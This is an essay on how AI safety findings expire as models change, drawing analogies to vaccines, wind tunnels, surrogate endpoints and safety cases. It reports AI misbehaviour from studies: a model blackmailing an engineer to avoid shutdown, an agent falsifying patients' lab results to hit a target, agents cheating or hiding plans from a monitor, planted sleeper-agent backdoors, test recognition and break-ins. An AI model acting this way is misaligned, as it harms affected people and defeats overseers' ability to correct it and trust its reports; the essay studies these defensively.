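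The paper appeared on 18 February 2026, 180 days after the last session. Participants had mostly used models from the Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 series and OpenAI's o3 and its relatives. GPT-5 became available in the study on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the last session. By publication, the same three companies had released Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and, the day before the paper appeared, Claude Sonnet 4.6, among others. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out the day after publication.

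The trial still provides a baseline. Experts had disagreed about how many novices could do this work with only the internet, and future trials can now compare their results with the 6.6% who did so in this one. The trial also shows that a model can beat experts on written questions without greatly helping beginners in a laboratory. One reason, which may still apply to models released after 2025, is probably that manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone do them. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

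The trial cannot show that current models give novices little help. It could not even rule out that mid-2025 models doubled novices' success. It also did not test experts, software built for biology, or whether a novice could set up a laboratory and carry out a whole project. Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst case.

This matters because people are using the result to judge risk. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts to predict the result, and later asked how it had changed their views. The forecasters and experts had expected success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without. According to METR's account, several people lowered their estimates of current risk somewhat. That is reasonable for the models in the trial, but anyone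 assessing the models on sale in February 2026 should have lowered their estimate by less. No laboratory trial of 2026 models appears to have followed.

### How many findings survive a given delay?

A simple formula shows how model turnover and delay combine. Suppose that a share *s* of findings still holds after each model generation, and that a generation lasts *g* months. After a lag of *L* months, the share that still holds is

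*s*^(*L*/*g*)

With *s* = 0.8 and *g* = 6, about 89% of findings survive three months and 41% survive two years. About one in 2,000 would survive the 17 years that people often quote for medicine. Half the findings would be out of date after about 19 months.

The value of 0.8 is an assumption, and the results depend heavily on it.

| Assumed survival per six-month generation | After 3 months | After 2 years | After 17 years |
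|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of findings | 77% | 13% | Almost none |
| 80% of findings | 89% | 41% | 0.05% |
| 95% of findings | 97% | 81% | 17% |
| Half the findings never expire; 60% of the rest survive each generation | 89% | 56% | 50% |

The last row also begins with 80% of findings surviving the first generation, but a very different share survives to the end. The formula assumes that all findings are equally fragile. If some are much more durable than others, the fragile ones disappear early and the rest last. The average survival rate over one generation then predicts long-run survival poorly, so researchers need to know which kinds of finding last.

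### What survives from one model to the next

Several studies have run the same safety tests on successive models. *V³AST-Bench (2026)* tests coding agents, AI models that write and run software by themselves. It compares Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.8 on 719 combinations of a task and the software that lets the model act, running each combination four times. Opus 4.6 had a safety failure on 403 combinations, and Opus 4.8 failed on 176 (44%) of those. Opus 4.8 passed 309 (98%) of the 316 that Opus 4.6 had passed. Results were similar for the Chinese model Qwen, where 56% of version 3.5's failures and 96% of its passes persisted in version 3.8.

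In these two families, evidence of a particular weakness expired much faster than evidence of safety. Developers fixing the problems they know about would explain this, though the comparison cannot establish the cause. The result is encouraging because an outdated warning usually does less harm than an outdated assurance.

However, assurances do not always last. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) gave agents 40 jobs in which they could meet a target by breaking a rule. In one job, the agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to a clinical trial, but the database contained only 30 eligible patients. One model overwrote the laboratory results of the other 25 patients so that they would qualify. Li and colleagues also compared nine models with their predecessors and found that misconduct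 had become more common in four families and less common in five.

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs (2026)* reports similarly mixed results across eight model releases. Attacks became more successful against GPT and Claude models and less successful against Pixtral and Qwen models. But Claude remained the least harmful family and Pixtral the most harmful, so the top and bottom of the ranking were more stable than the scores.

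A conclusion about the effect of model size can reverse from one model generation to the next. *The Granularity Gap (2026)* measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in Google's Gemini models. In generation 2.5, the larger Pro model was more sycophantic than the smaller Flash model, with average scores of 1.94 and 1.71. In generation 3.0, Pro was slightly less sycophantic than Flash, with scores of 1.46 and 1.53. Attacks can be even less durable. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations (2026)* found that attacks that worked on one generation of Google's open-weight Gemma models rarely worked on another.

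*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff (2026)* provides the best evidence for stability. Between Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, the share of harmless requests that Meta's models refused rose only from 6.6% to 8.6% on one test, and harmful answers stayed below 0.12%. Refusal behaviour differed more between developers' model families than between generations of the same family. This stability may depend on developers keeping the same aims in post-training, and the study could not predict whether they would.

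No single value of *s* fits all these results. Scores and particular weaknesses change quickly, while differences between developers can last for several generations.

### Evidence is often old when it appears

The remaining quantity in the formula is the lag, *L*. Bin Tareaf and colleagues searched the medical literature from January 2023 to June 2026 and found 11,628 records on language models. They measured the time from the release of the newest model family named in a paper to the paper's publication. The average lag rose from about four months to 18. The median was 21 months for randomised trials, the strongest form of evidence, and three months for preprints. If 80% of findings survive each six-month generation, about 46% survive for 21 months.

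Bin Tareaf and colleagues blame the choice of model rather than the length of the trials. About 62% of the randomised trials tested a model family that its developer had stopped updating, often GPT-3.5. Among papers on families still receiving updates, randomised trials used models no older than other studies did. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a developer may abandon a family while a long trial is still running, so excluding abandoned families also excludes many of the slowest trials. The comparison also included only 22 randomised trials.

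*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), a larger audit covering five fields, including medicine, law and coding, found that the median paper tested models that scored 10.45 points lower on Epoch's index than the best model then available. The gap was 3.5 points among 746 papers that stated when they had run their tests. Estimated test dates may have inflated the larger figure, or researchers who report dates may also use newer models. Just over half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general rather than about the models tested.

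Both audits mainly cover research on what AI can do in other professions, so the delays in safety research may differ. Old evidence can also still be correct, as Gringras and Salahshoor point out. But readers cannot tell whether an old result still holds unless somebody repeats the test, which seems to be rare. Iacono examined 40 papers and reports from the year to July 2026 and found that only three had clearly repeated part of their evaluation on a successor model. The sample was small and hand-picked, and Iacono worked alone and wrote the paper in two days with an AI model's help, so the finding cannot give a rate for the whole field.

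### How medicine copes with change

A safety method can remain in use after the evidence for it is out of date. Developers still use versions of reinforcement learning from human feedback, about eight six-month generations after OpenAI's 2022 work, but an experiment on a chatbot from 2022 is weak evidence of how well the same training controls an agent in 2026. The laboratory trial's procedure could also be used again on any new model, even if its success rates no longer applied.

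Medicine already handles some products this way. The influenza virus changes so quickly that the World Health Organization recommends new vaccine strains twice a year, once for each hemisphere. Manufacturers keep their production process and replace the strains, and regulators do not require a new large trial of effectiveness each time. Health agencies then measure how well the vaccine works in practice. In the United States, effectiveness was about 60% in the winter of 2010–11 and 19% in 2014–15. The process for updating the vaccine lasts from year to year, but the vaccine's effectiveness still has to be measured every season.

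The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a comparable arrangement for medical software. A company can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what risks they may bring. If the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. For example, it could retrain an X-ray-reading program on images from a new type of machine, as long as the retrained program passes the tests in the plan.

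Both arrangements rely on knowing in advance what will change. A new influenza strain goes into a familiar vaccine, and the software company has to name its changes before it makes them. A frontier developer can also describe the change in advance when it retrains a filter to catch new jailbreaks. It can't do this for a much more capable successor model, because it won't know all of the model's abilities until after training and testing. Change plans could therefore work for safeguards and minor updates, but a new generation of models needs fresh evidence.

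The COVID-19 vaccines show how quickly medicine can produce fresh evidence. *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* (Hanney, Wooding and colleagues, June 2020) asked how a vaccine might take 17 months instead of 17 years. It identified four ways to save time: spend more money, run stages in parallel, accept more risk and improve procedures. Some teams continued their animal studies during the first human trials, and planned the next trials before the first had finished. Money from governments and donors made it less risky for companies to begin expensive work before they knew whether a vaccine would succeed.

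Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine in December 2020, less than eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. But the work had begun much earlier. The Oxford team had already been developing a vaccine against a related coronavirus, and an international coalition founded in 2017 had paid for research on an unknown future "Disease X". When the new virus appeared, researchers could put its genetic sequence into vaccine designs they already had.

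AI safety researchers could prepare in the same way, by keeping a laboratory, trained staff and a fixed set of tasks ready for each new model. The trial by Hong and colleagues cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, although the laboratory sessions lasted only eight weeks. According to METR, most of the costs are fixed, and adding another model is straightforward once the participants are in place. METR proposes running such trials twice a year, or running one continuously and recruiting new participants as new models come out.

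### Evidence with an expiry condition

These examples suggest changing the remedy for AI so that researchers keep updating the evidence instead of publishing it once. Medical researchers already do this in living systematic reviews, searching regularly for new studies and revising their conclusions when the evidence changes. During the pandemic, an Australian group updated its treatment guidelines every week. A living review of inoculation prompting could list each model researchers have tested it on, how well it worked and what weaknesses have appeared since. Bin Tareaf and colleagues published the code behind their survey so that others can regenerate it as new papers come out.

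A living review is only as current as the studies in it, so researchers also need to test each new model soon after its release. They can automate much of this work. Li and colleagues have made their scenarios and code public. They first published their paper in December 2025, and the current version covers models released in April 2026. A developer could run the same tests before release and publish the results next to those of its previous model.

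Automated tests can also give false assurance. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish between tests and real use, and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Developers may train on public test questions, by accident or on purpose. No automated test can replace a laboratory trial with human beginners, but such a trial takes longer than the days or few weeks that companies usually have between finishing a model and planning its release. METR therefore suggests using quick benchmarks for every model, and slower trials every six months to check whether the benchmarks still predict what people can do.

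Finally, researchers should state when readers should stop relying on each result. Iacono recommends that they name the changes that would call for a new test. Which changes matter depends on the claim. A model's score or ranking may be out of date after one release, while a finding about how far people trust AI may last for years. Nobody has yet tested Iacono's proposal.

Hong and colleagues could have stated, for example, that their result applied to novices using ordinary chatbots, and that it would lapse once a model scored more than five points above GPT-5 on Epoch's index. The five-point threshold is arbitrary, and a biology benchmark would probably be a better measure. But under this rule the result would have lapsed on 5 February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. The paper appeared thirteen days later, so readers would have known from the start that the result described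 an earlier generation of models.

When evidence expires, its conclusion becomes uncertain but may still be true. The expiry date will have little effect unless someone has decided in advance what to do when it passes. A developer that relied on the trial to justify weak safeguards could promise to strengthen them when the evidence expires, and to relax them only after a new trial. It would need to have the stronger safeguards ready by then, because recent filters for biological and chemical weapons probably took teams of engineers months to build.

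Running slow trials after release works only if the developer can still change the product. A company that runs a model on its own servers can tighten its filters after a worrying result, so it may be acceptable to wait a few months for the next trial. For an open-weight model, a trial that finds a serious danger six months after release is too late, so the slow tests have to be done before release.

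## Can a safety method be tested before the system it must protect exists?

Even the earliest pre-release test needs a model to test, and some safety methods have to be ready before that model exists. A failure in a much more capable model could be hard to notice or impossible to undo. Such a model might hide a dangerous tendency from its testers, who would then release it believing it was safe. It might also copy itself to computers that its developer doesn't control. A developer who starts work on a remedy after the first failure of this kind may be too late.

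OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches a capability threshold called Critical, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it. In August 2026, OpenAI had early evidence that its Astra model might meet this threshold for cybersecurity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. OpenAI confirmed this on 1 September in *Path to Astra*, so the rule already applies to a real model.

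Medical researchers seldom have to test a treatment before the disease exists. They can give a new heart drug to some people with heart disease and see whether it helps. Medicine's translational gap begins only after such trials have succeeded. Nobody can run an equivalent trial of a safety method meant for a future model, so a developer who hesitates to adopt one may be waiting for evidence that does not exist yet.

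Researchers disagree about how many safety methods need to be ready in advance. If each model is only a little more capable than the last, new dangers should appear first in a mild form, and developers can respond as they go. Some incidents at Anthropic support both sides. Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during hacking exercises that a faulty set-up had left connected to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had shown recklessness and biased reasoning, and it had described milder forms of both in reports on earlier models. The danger had therefore appeared early, but Anthropic's pre-release tests did not show how severe it had become.

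### Testing small aircraft in place of large ones

Aircraft designers also need evidence about something nobody has built, and they get much of it from small models in wind tunnels. They know when they can trust a small model because of work by the engineer Osborne Reynolds, who published experiments on water flowing through pipes in 1883. Whether the flow stays smooth or becomes turbulent depends on a single number, now called the Reynolds number:

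Re = ρ*vL*/μ

Here ρ is the fluid's density, *v* its speed relative to the object, *L* the object's length and μ the fluid's viscosity, or resistance to flowing. If two objects have the same shape and the same Reynolds number, fluid flows around them in the same pattern, because the equations of motion become identical once engineers measure every length and speed as a multiple of the object's own. They can then convert the forces on a small object into the forces on a large one.

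A light aircraft wing that measures 1.5 metres from front to back and flies at 50 metres per second has a Reynolds number of 5 million in ordinary air (density 1.2 kg/m³, viscosity 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ kg/(m·s)). A one-tenth-scale model in the same air at the same speed has a Reynolds number of only 500,000. To reach 5 million, the wind tunnel must blow the air ten times as fast, at 500 metres per second.

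At that speed the test no longer works. Sound travels at about 340 metres per second, so at 500 metres per second shock waves form that the real aircraft would never meet. The simple equations assume that air keeps a constant density, which is a good approximation only up to about 30% of the speed of sound. Above that, the designer also has to match the Mach number, which is the speed divided by the speed of sound. In ordinary air, a one-tenth-scale model can therefore reproduce the flow around an object only if the object moves slower than about 10 metres per second.

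Engineers got round this by raising the air pressure. At ten times normal pressure, air is ten times as dense but hardly more viscous, so at 50 metres per second the small model matches the full-size wing on both numbers. The United States built a pressurised tunnel for this purpose in the early 1920s. When engineers can't match the numbers, they at least know they are taking a risk. In the 1960s, tests of Lockheed's C-141 transport at too low a Reynolds number gave the wrong position for a shock wave on the wing, and the loads on the real aircraft differed from those its designers expected.

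Small-scale testing depends on knowing which quantities must match between the test and the full-scale system, and where that match stops holding. AI safety researchers would need the same knowledge to use small-scale tests as confidently as other fields do.

### What scaling laws predict

The nearest thing to a Reynolds number in AI is a scaling law. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models and fitted this formula to the results:

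*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*L* is the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token of text. *N* is the number of parameters, *D* the number of tokens in the training data, and the other letters are constants. The estimated value of α is about 0.34, so using ten times as many parameters cuts the middle term by just over half. With a similar law, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from training runs that each used no more than a thousandth of the computing used to train GPT-4.

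Loss is a poor guide to safety because it averages over all the text a model predicts. A model that gives weapon instructions to one user in a million can have almost the same loss as a model that never does. Trends in particular abilities can also reverse. OpenAI's GPT-4 report includes a task on which models had to judge whether a bet was sensible, instead of whether it had paid off. Larger models had done worse and worse at it, so extending the trend would have predicted that GPT-4 would do badly, but it did very well.

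Researchers have found some laws that are closer to safety. Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI studied in 2022 what happens when developers push a model to please an imperfect judge. They let a large model stand in for true human preferences, trained smaller models to imitate it, and then used the small ones as judges. When they generated many answers and kept the one that a small judge liked best, the true score followed

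*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)

where *d* measures how far the selection has moved the answers from the original model's, and α and β are constants unrelated to those in the formula for loss. The true score rises at first, peaks at *d* = α/2β and then falls, although the small judge's score keeps going up. The constants changed smoothly with the size of the judge, so a researcher could estimate how much pressure a larger judge would tolerate.

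This law describes a real safety problem, but in an artificial setting where a model defines the right answer. No published law appears to predict, from small models, how often a much larger one will deceive its users or exceed its instructions. The reversal in Gemini's sycophancy between generations suggests that such a law would have to account for much more than model size.

Developers still rely on small tests. Help Net Security reports that in August 2026 OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it trained at smaller scale to gather evidence about the models' behaviour. This was sensible, because a dangerous tendency in a small run is a good reason to stop. Finding no such tendency is much weaker evidence, because nobody knows which quantities must match between the small run and the large one for the result to carry over.

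### Weak supervisors and strong students

Without a reliable law, researchers use proxies, which are existing models or set-ups that stand in for a future model they cannot yet test. They use some of these proxies to study how people could supervise a model that is better than they are at the task. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) presents this as one of the main questions for alignment research, since models already help to develop their successors.

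In December 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI replaced the human supervisor with a weak model. They trained a small model, about as capable as GPT-2, on correct answers, and had it label new examples, including many it got wrong. They then trained GPT-4 on these flawed labels. For comparison, they also trained GPT-4 on the correct ones. Their measure was the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovered:

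(strong model with weak labels − weak model) / (strong model with correct labels − weak model)

Suppose the weak model gets 60% of questions right, and GPT-4 gets 90% after training on correct labels but 75% after training on the weak model's labels. GPT-4 has then recovered half the gap between 60% and 90%. Burns and colleagues found that GPT-4 recovered about half the gap on language tasks, and nearly 80% of it when they changed the training so that GPT-4 could keep its own answer when it was confident. But it usually recovered only about 10% when the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, which is the task most like the training that developers use to align their models.

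Burns and colleagues also gave two reasons their proxy could mislead. GPT-4 had been trained on a great deal of text by people who could do these tasks, so the weak labels may only have brought out abilities it already had. A model could not have learned superhuman abilities from human text in this way. Future models will also have been trained on many examples of human error, so they may copy their human supervisors' mistakes more easily than GPT-4 copied a small model's.

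According to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, AI agents that proposed and tested their own ideas have since done better than human researchers on the same problem. Jengar (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task*, reports that nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% of the gap in five days for $18,000, while the human researchers recovered 23% in seven days. Even a perfect score would not answer the two objections, because the agents improved the result on the proxy without making the proxy more like a person supervising a superhuman model.

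### Models trained to misbehave

Other researchers create the problem on purpose to test remedies on it. In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of "sleeper agents". They trained models to write safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes if it gave 2024. The hidden behaviour persisted through the usual safety training, most strongly in the largest models. Training against examples of the bad behaviour sometimes made the models better at recognising the trigger, so they misbehaved only when it was present and therefore looked safer.

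Three months later, another Anthropic team showed that a simple probe on the activations could detect almost perfectly when these models were about to misbehave. The team warned that the signal might be so clear because of the way the researchers had planted the behaviour. A tendency that develops by itself over months of training may leave no such trace. The same doubt applies to the alarming finding that the behaviour survived safety training, because Hubinger and colleagues had tied it to a trigger that would rarely appear in ordinary safety training.

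The great advantage of a planted problem is that researchers know the right answer, so they can score attempts to find it. They could not do this with a naturally trained model. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. Three teams could examine the model's parameters and training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth team could only talk to the model, and it failed.

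Anthropic's work on the 2026 incidents shows how differently a model with a planted flaw can behave from a production model. The company simulated the July attack on Hugging Face and tested several models in the simulation. A variant of Claude Opus 4.8 deliberately trained to cheat on tasks carried out the attack regularly, while none of the production models did. The experiment supports the idea that a habit of cheating can lead to worse behavior, but it can't be used to predict how often a model will behave this way if its developer tries to prevent cheating.

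### Ten failures that already existed

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, avoided the doubts about planted behaviour by choosing ten failures that small open-weight models (2 to 7 billion parameters) already exhibit. These included deception, sycophancy, reward hacking, leaks of private information and compliance with jailbreaks. For each failure, four AI agents surveyed the literature and five others, all based on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to remove it through training.

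An agent would propose a method, write it up as a short paper and submit its code to an AI monitor for approval. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received a score. The agents shared their results and could continue for up to 48 hours. They were not allowed to use test questions as training data or copy the answers of a stronger model. On each benchmark *b*, the score was the share of the distance to a perfect result that the method had closed:

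closed(*b*) = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

Chen and colleagues combined three to five benchmarks by taking the geometric mean, which lowers the score when progress is uneven. A method that closes 90%, 40% and 10% of the distance on three benchmarks has an ordinary average of 47% but a geometric mean of 33%. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero overall.

The leading method for each of the ten failures also worked on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues then applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the improvements held. They also tested for the failures with Petri, a tool in which one AI model acts out scenarios meant to draw misbehaviour from another, and found improvements for almost every failure. When agents worked towards only one benchmark, the result did not generalise.

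Twenty-eight safety researchers each spent up to eight hours devising a method for one of seven failures. According to Anthropic, the best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, and on deception it closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the human idea. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct contest because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

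An AI monitor also found cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts (2.4%). Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance, and some disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. Chen and colleagues reported no methods from attempts in which they had detected cheating, but they point out that an agent trying harder to avoid detection could do more damage.

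A final experiment came closer to the situation that matters by having Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the best of more than 50 attempts scored 65% on Petri using only about 2,400 examples, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. However, Sonnet 5 was almost as capable as the model it was improving, scoring 156 on Epoch's index to Opus 4.8's 158. The result therefore provides little evidence about a much stronger successor, and nobody has tested whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks.

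All ten failures were well known and had public benchmarks. A failure that first appears in a future model has no benchmark, so the agents would have no score to improve, and a developer using inoculation prompting could not name the failure. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to forecast each generation's failures from information about the previous one. Researchers could test this forecaster on past generations, whose failures they already know.

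Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, worry about automated research on questions that no benchmark can settle. An AI research programme might produce convincing work with serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice. The developer would then train the next model, wrongly believing it had solved the problem. This is more dangerous than knowing that no solution exists, because a developer who knows that can still decide to wait.

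### Animal studies and surrogate endpoints

Medical researchers use proxies too, and have long experience of their failures. In March 2006, six healthy men in London received TGN1412, an antibody meant to treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. The dose was 500 times smaller than one that had not harmed monkeys. Within hours all six were seriously ill, and several of their organs began to fail. All six survived. Scientists later found that certain human immune cells carry the molecule that the drug activates, but the same cells in the monkeys do not, so testing on the monkeys could not have revealed the danger at any dose.

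A proxy in AI can lack the relevant part in the same way. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. They attribute the blackmail largely to a gap in the safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chat. That training had been enough while people mainly used the models for conversation, but not once the models could use tools and act by themselves. Success in chat would not have revealed the gap.

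Some diseases, such as smallpox, have no patients to enroll in a trial, and deliberately infecting people would be unethical. Since 2002, the FDA has been able to accept animal evidence of effectiveness in such cases if human studies support the drug's safety. Scientists must understand reasonably well how the disease does harm and how the drug prevents it. They normally need results in more than one species, and the benefit they measure in animals must relate clearly to the benefit they want in people. The FDA approved the smallpox drug tecovirimat this way in 2018. There is still some uncertainty about how well it works in people. When investigators later gave it to patients with mpox, a related disease, their lesions healed no faster than with a placebo.

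AI safety researchers could adopt similar conditions for methods they can test only on proxies. They could ask for an explanation of why the method works, results on several unrelated model families, and a reason to think the explanation will still apply to a more capable model. These conditions would separate the better-supported methods from those that merely scored well once, though they would not prove that a method will work.

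With a surrogate endpoint, a different kind of stand-in, investigators study real patients but measure something they can observe sooner than the outcome they care about, such as blood pressure instead of strokes. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because survivors with irregular heartbeats are more likely to die. A large US trial then compared two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, with a placebo in patients whose heartbeat the drugs had steadied. Of the 755 patients on the drugs, 63 died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo.

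In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict test for surrogates. Once we know a patient's result on the surrogate, also knowing which treatment the patient received should not help us predict the true outcome. The surrogate used for the heart drugs failed this test badly. A safety benchmark passes it only if two models with the same score behave equally well in use, no matter how their developers achieved the score.

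Kutasov and colleagues warn that training a model on examples that resemble a test can hide a problem without removing it. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in situations much like their test, and misbehaviour fell from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons, it fell to about 3%. They got the same reduction from a much smaller set of conversations in which the model only advised a user facing an ethical problem. On a broader assessment, the model trained on this advice did better than those trained on imitations of the test.

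Tests based on real incidents may be better surrogates. OpenAI reports that when its models improved on such tests, they also behaved more safely in use. This is only a company's brief account of its own product, but the idea is plausible because each test is based on at least one confirmed case of a model failing in use.

### Models that recognise tests

Monkeys in a drug safety experiment don't behave differently because they are being tested, but an AI model might. Volkswagen is a better comparison. It sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and turned on the full pollution controls during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers did this on purpose, but an AI model may come to treat tests differently without anyone intending it. Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models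 could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use much better than chance.

The effect on a test's result is easy to calculate if we make some simplifying assumptions. Let *p* be the rate of misbehaviour when a model takes a situation to be real, *q* the rate when it takes it to be a test, and *r* the share of tests it recognises. The measured rate is then

(1 − *r*)*p* + *rq*

Suppose that a model's true rate of misbehaviour, *p*, is 10% and that it recognises 90% of tests. If it always behaves well in the tests it recognises, the measured rate is 1%, a tenth of the true one. If it misbehaves more often in those tests because it predicts no real consequences, and that rate, *q*, is 30%, the measured rate is 28%. The error can go in either direction, so testers can't correct for it by adding a safety margin.

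In simulations after the incidents, Anthropic's newest models took seriously harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. This could mean that they would behave better in reality. But Claude Mythos 5 had said the same thing during one of the real break-ins, despite strong evidence that it was on the open internet. If a model can mistake reality for a test, its behaviour in tests it recognises is also relevant to the real world. Anthropic had never tested its models in an exercise that mixed signs of reality and simulation and had no permitted solution.

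Researchers can make tests more realistic, but a more capable model will probably be better at detecting the remaining flaws. Independent engineers discovered Volkswagen's deception by measuring emissions on the road. Developers can similarly monitor models in ordinary use. This avoids artificial tests but provides evidence only about a model already running.

### Safety cases

Nuclear and aviation engineers combine a similar mixture of calculations, scale models, component tests and experience in a safety case. Safety cases began in the British nuclear industry in 1965, and by 2014 about three quarters of British military aircraft had one written in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard type of diagram. A safety case starts with a top-level goal, such as "this system will not cause a catastrophe". The engineers list the events that could defeat it, divide the goal into smaller ones, and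 explain how the evidence supports each of them. Someone with the authority then decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

Part of a safety case for an AI agent might address deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well when observed while pursuing other aims. The last column of the table shows the difficulty when the model does not exist yet.

| Stage | Control | Evidence | Available before the model exists? |
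|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Remove training tasks that reward cheating | A review of the tasks; the rate of cheating in a smaller run | Yes, but the smaller run is a proxy |
| Deployment | Release the model only if it passes tests for deception | Results on the finished model | No |
| After deployment | Monitor the agent and stop it if it breaks a rule | The share of staged violations that the monitor catches | Only with existing models |

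Besides presenting the evidence, someone must argue that the violations the developer staged resemble those a more capable agent would commit. This argument is often the weakest step, and writing it down gives critics a specific claim to challenge.

In March 2026, Feakins and two colleagues at the University of York argued that AI researchers had borrowed the term "safety case" without much of its substance. Most of the AI work is about whether a finished model is safe to deploy, whereas safety engineers expect the case to begin with the design and continue until the system's retirement. They wrote that an aircraft is safe because its makers reduced the dangers at every stage, not merely because it didn't crash in tests. They also found an AI safety case template that gave no argument connecting its evidence to the claim that a system posed no risk of a new kind of cyberattack.

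The success of safety cases in other industries is no reason to expect them to work in AI if the AI versions leave out what made them useful. Older industries have also produced inadequate safety cases. In 2006 a fire destroyed a British Nimrod patrol aircraft over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people aboard. The aircraft had a recent safety case, but an official review found that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe and had treated the work as paperwork.

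The York criticism is persuasive about procedure. A safety case that covers a model's whole life would make developers consider dangerous training tasks before using them, when changes are easier to make. But better procedure cannot supply the missing evidence. Feakins and colleagues accept that many of their field's quantitative methods may not suit frontier AI, and that the industry has no agreed standards from which to derive safety requirements.

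Developers have made limited use of safety cases so far. Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to them in their safety frameworks, and researchers at the UK AI Security Institute have published sketches and templates. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September 2026, goes further and calls for developers to be required to produce structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. This would move the decision from a model's release to its training, as the York critics would want. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability adds complexity that makes them harder to write than in aviation or nuclear power.

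The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that OpenAI's proposals might not be enough but would greatly improve on current practice. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to public release. The company's own advisory group and a committee of its foundation's board may examine the decisions. The value of the reviews will depend on whether anyone has to answer an outsider's objections to the safety argument.

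### Planning for accidents that have not happened

Some older fields also prepare for dangers they have not yet seen. Nuclear engineers plan for reactor accidents that have never happened, and health agencies prepare for diseases that doctors have not yet encountered. Mengesha used both as models for AI emergency planning.

Nuclear engineers divide an accident into steps whose probabilities they can estimate. If a pump fails once in 100 attempts and its backup does too, both should fail together once in 10,000. In 1975, when the United States had never had a meltdown at a large commercial plant, an official study used this method to estimate one core meltdown per 20,000 years of reactor operation. The world's power reactors have since run for a total of about 20,000 years, and five cores have melted, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. The estimate was for American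 designs of the time, so the comparison is rough. But the study had correctly drawn attention to small leaks and operators' mistakes, which together caused the accident at Three Mile Island.

The calculation for the pumps is valid only if they fail independently. At Fukushima, one tsunami flooded most of the emergency generators at once. Bengio and colleagues describe how AI developers also rely on several layers of protection, so that one can catch what another misses. If each of three independent layers stops 90% of harmful actions, one in 1,000 gets through. If all three miss the same 10%, one in ten gets through. Anthropic found a shared failure of this kind when it tried new monitors on its past incidents. In the break-in by Claude Mythos 5, the model's false belief that the environment was simulated had overcome its caution. One type of monitor would have missed the break-in because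 the model's written reasoning persuaded the monitor of the same thing.

Nuclear engineers can plan for accidents they have never seen because they understand a reactor's parts. They know how steel weakens with heat, and they have tested emergency cooling in a small reactor built for the purpose. AI researchers have no comparable knowledge of what makes a model deceptive. Pandemic preparedness is a closer comparison, because much of it works against any disease. Hospitals can stock protective equipment, and laboratories can watch for unusual infections, without knowing which virus will come.

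The equivalent for AI is to limit what a model can do, whatever its intentions turn out to be. OpenAI now believes that developers should train frontier models without live internet access. It has its strongest models attack its own containment by trying to reach the internet or communicate with agents they are supposed to be isolated from. Developers can run these tests today, and the results don't depend on whether a future model will be honest. But a barrier that holds against today's models may not hold against a more capable one. Containment therefore gives a developer time to study a new model, but can't replace a method for making it safe.

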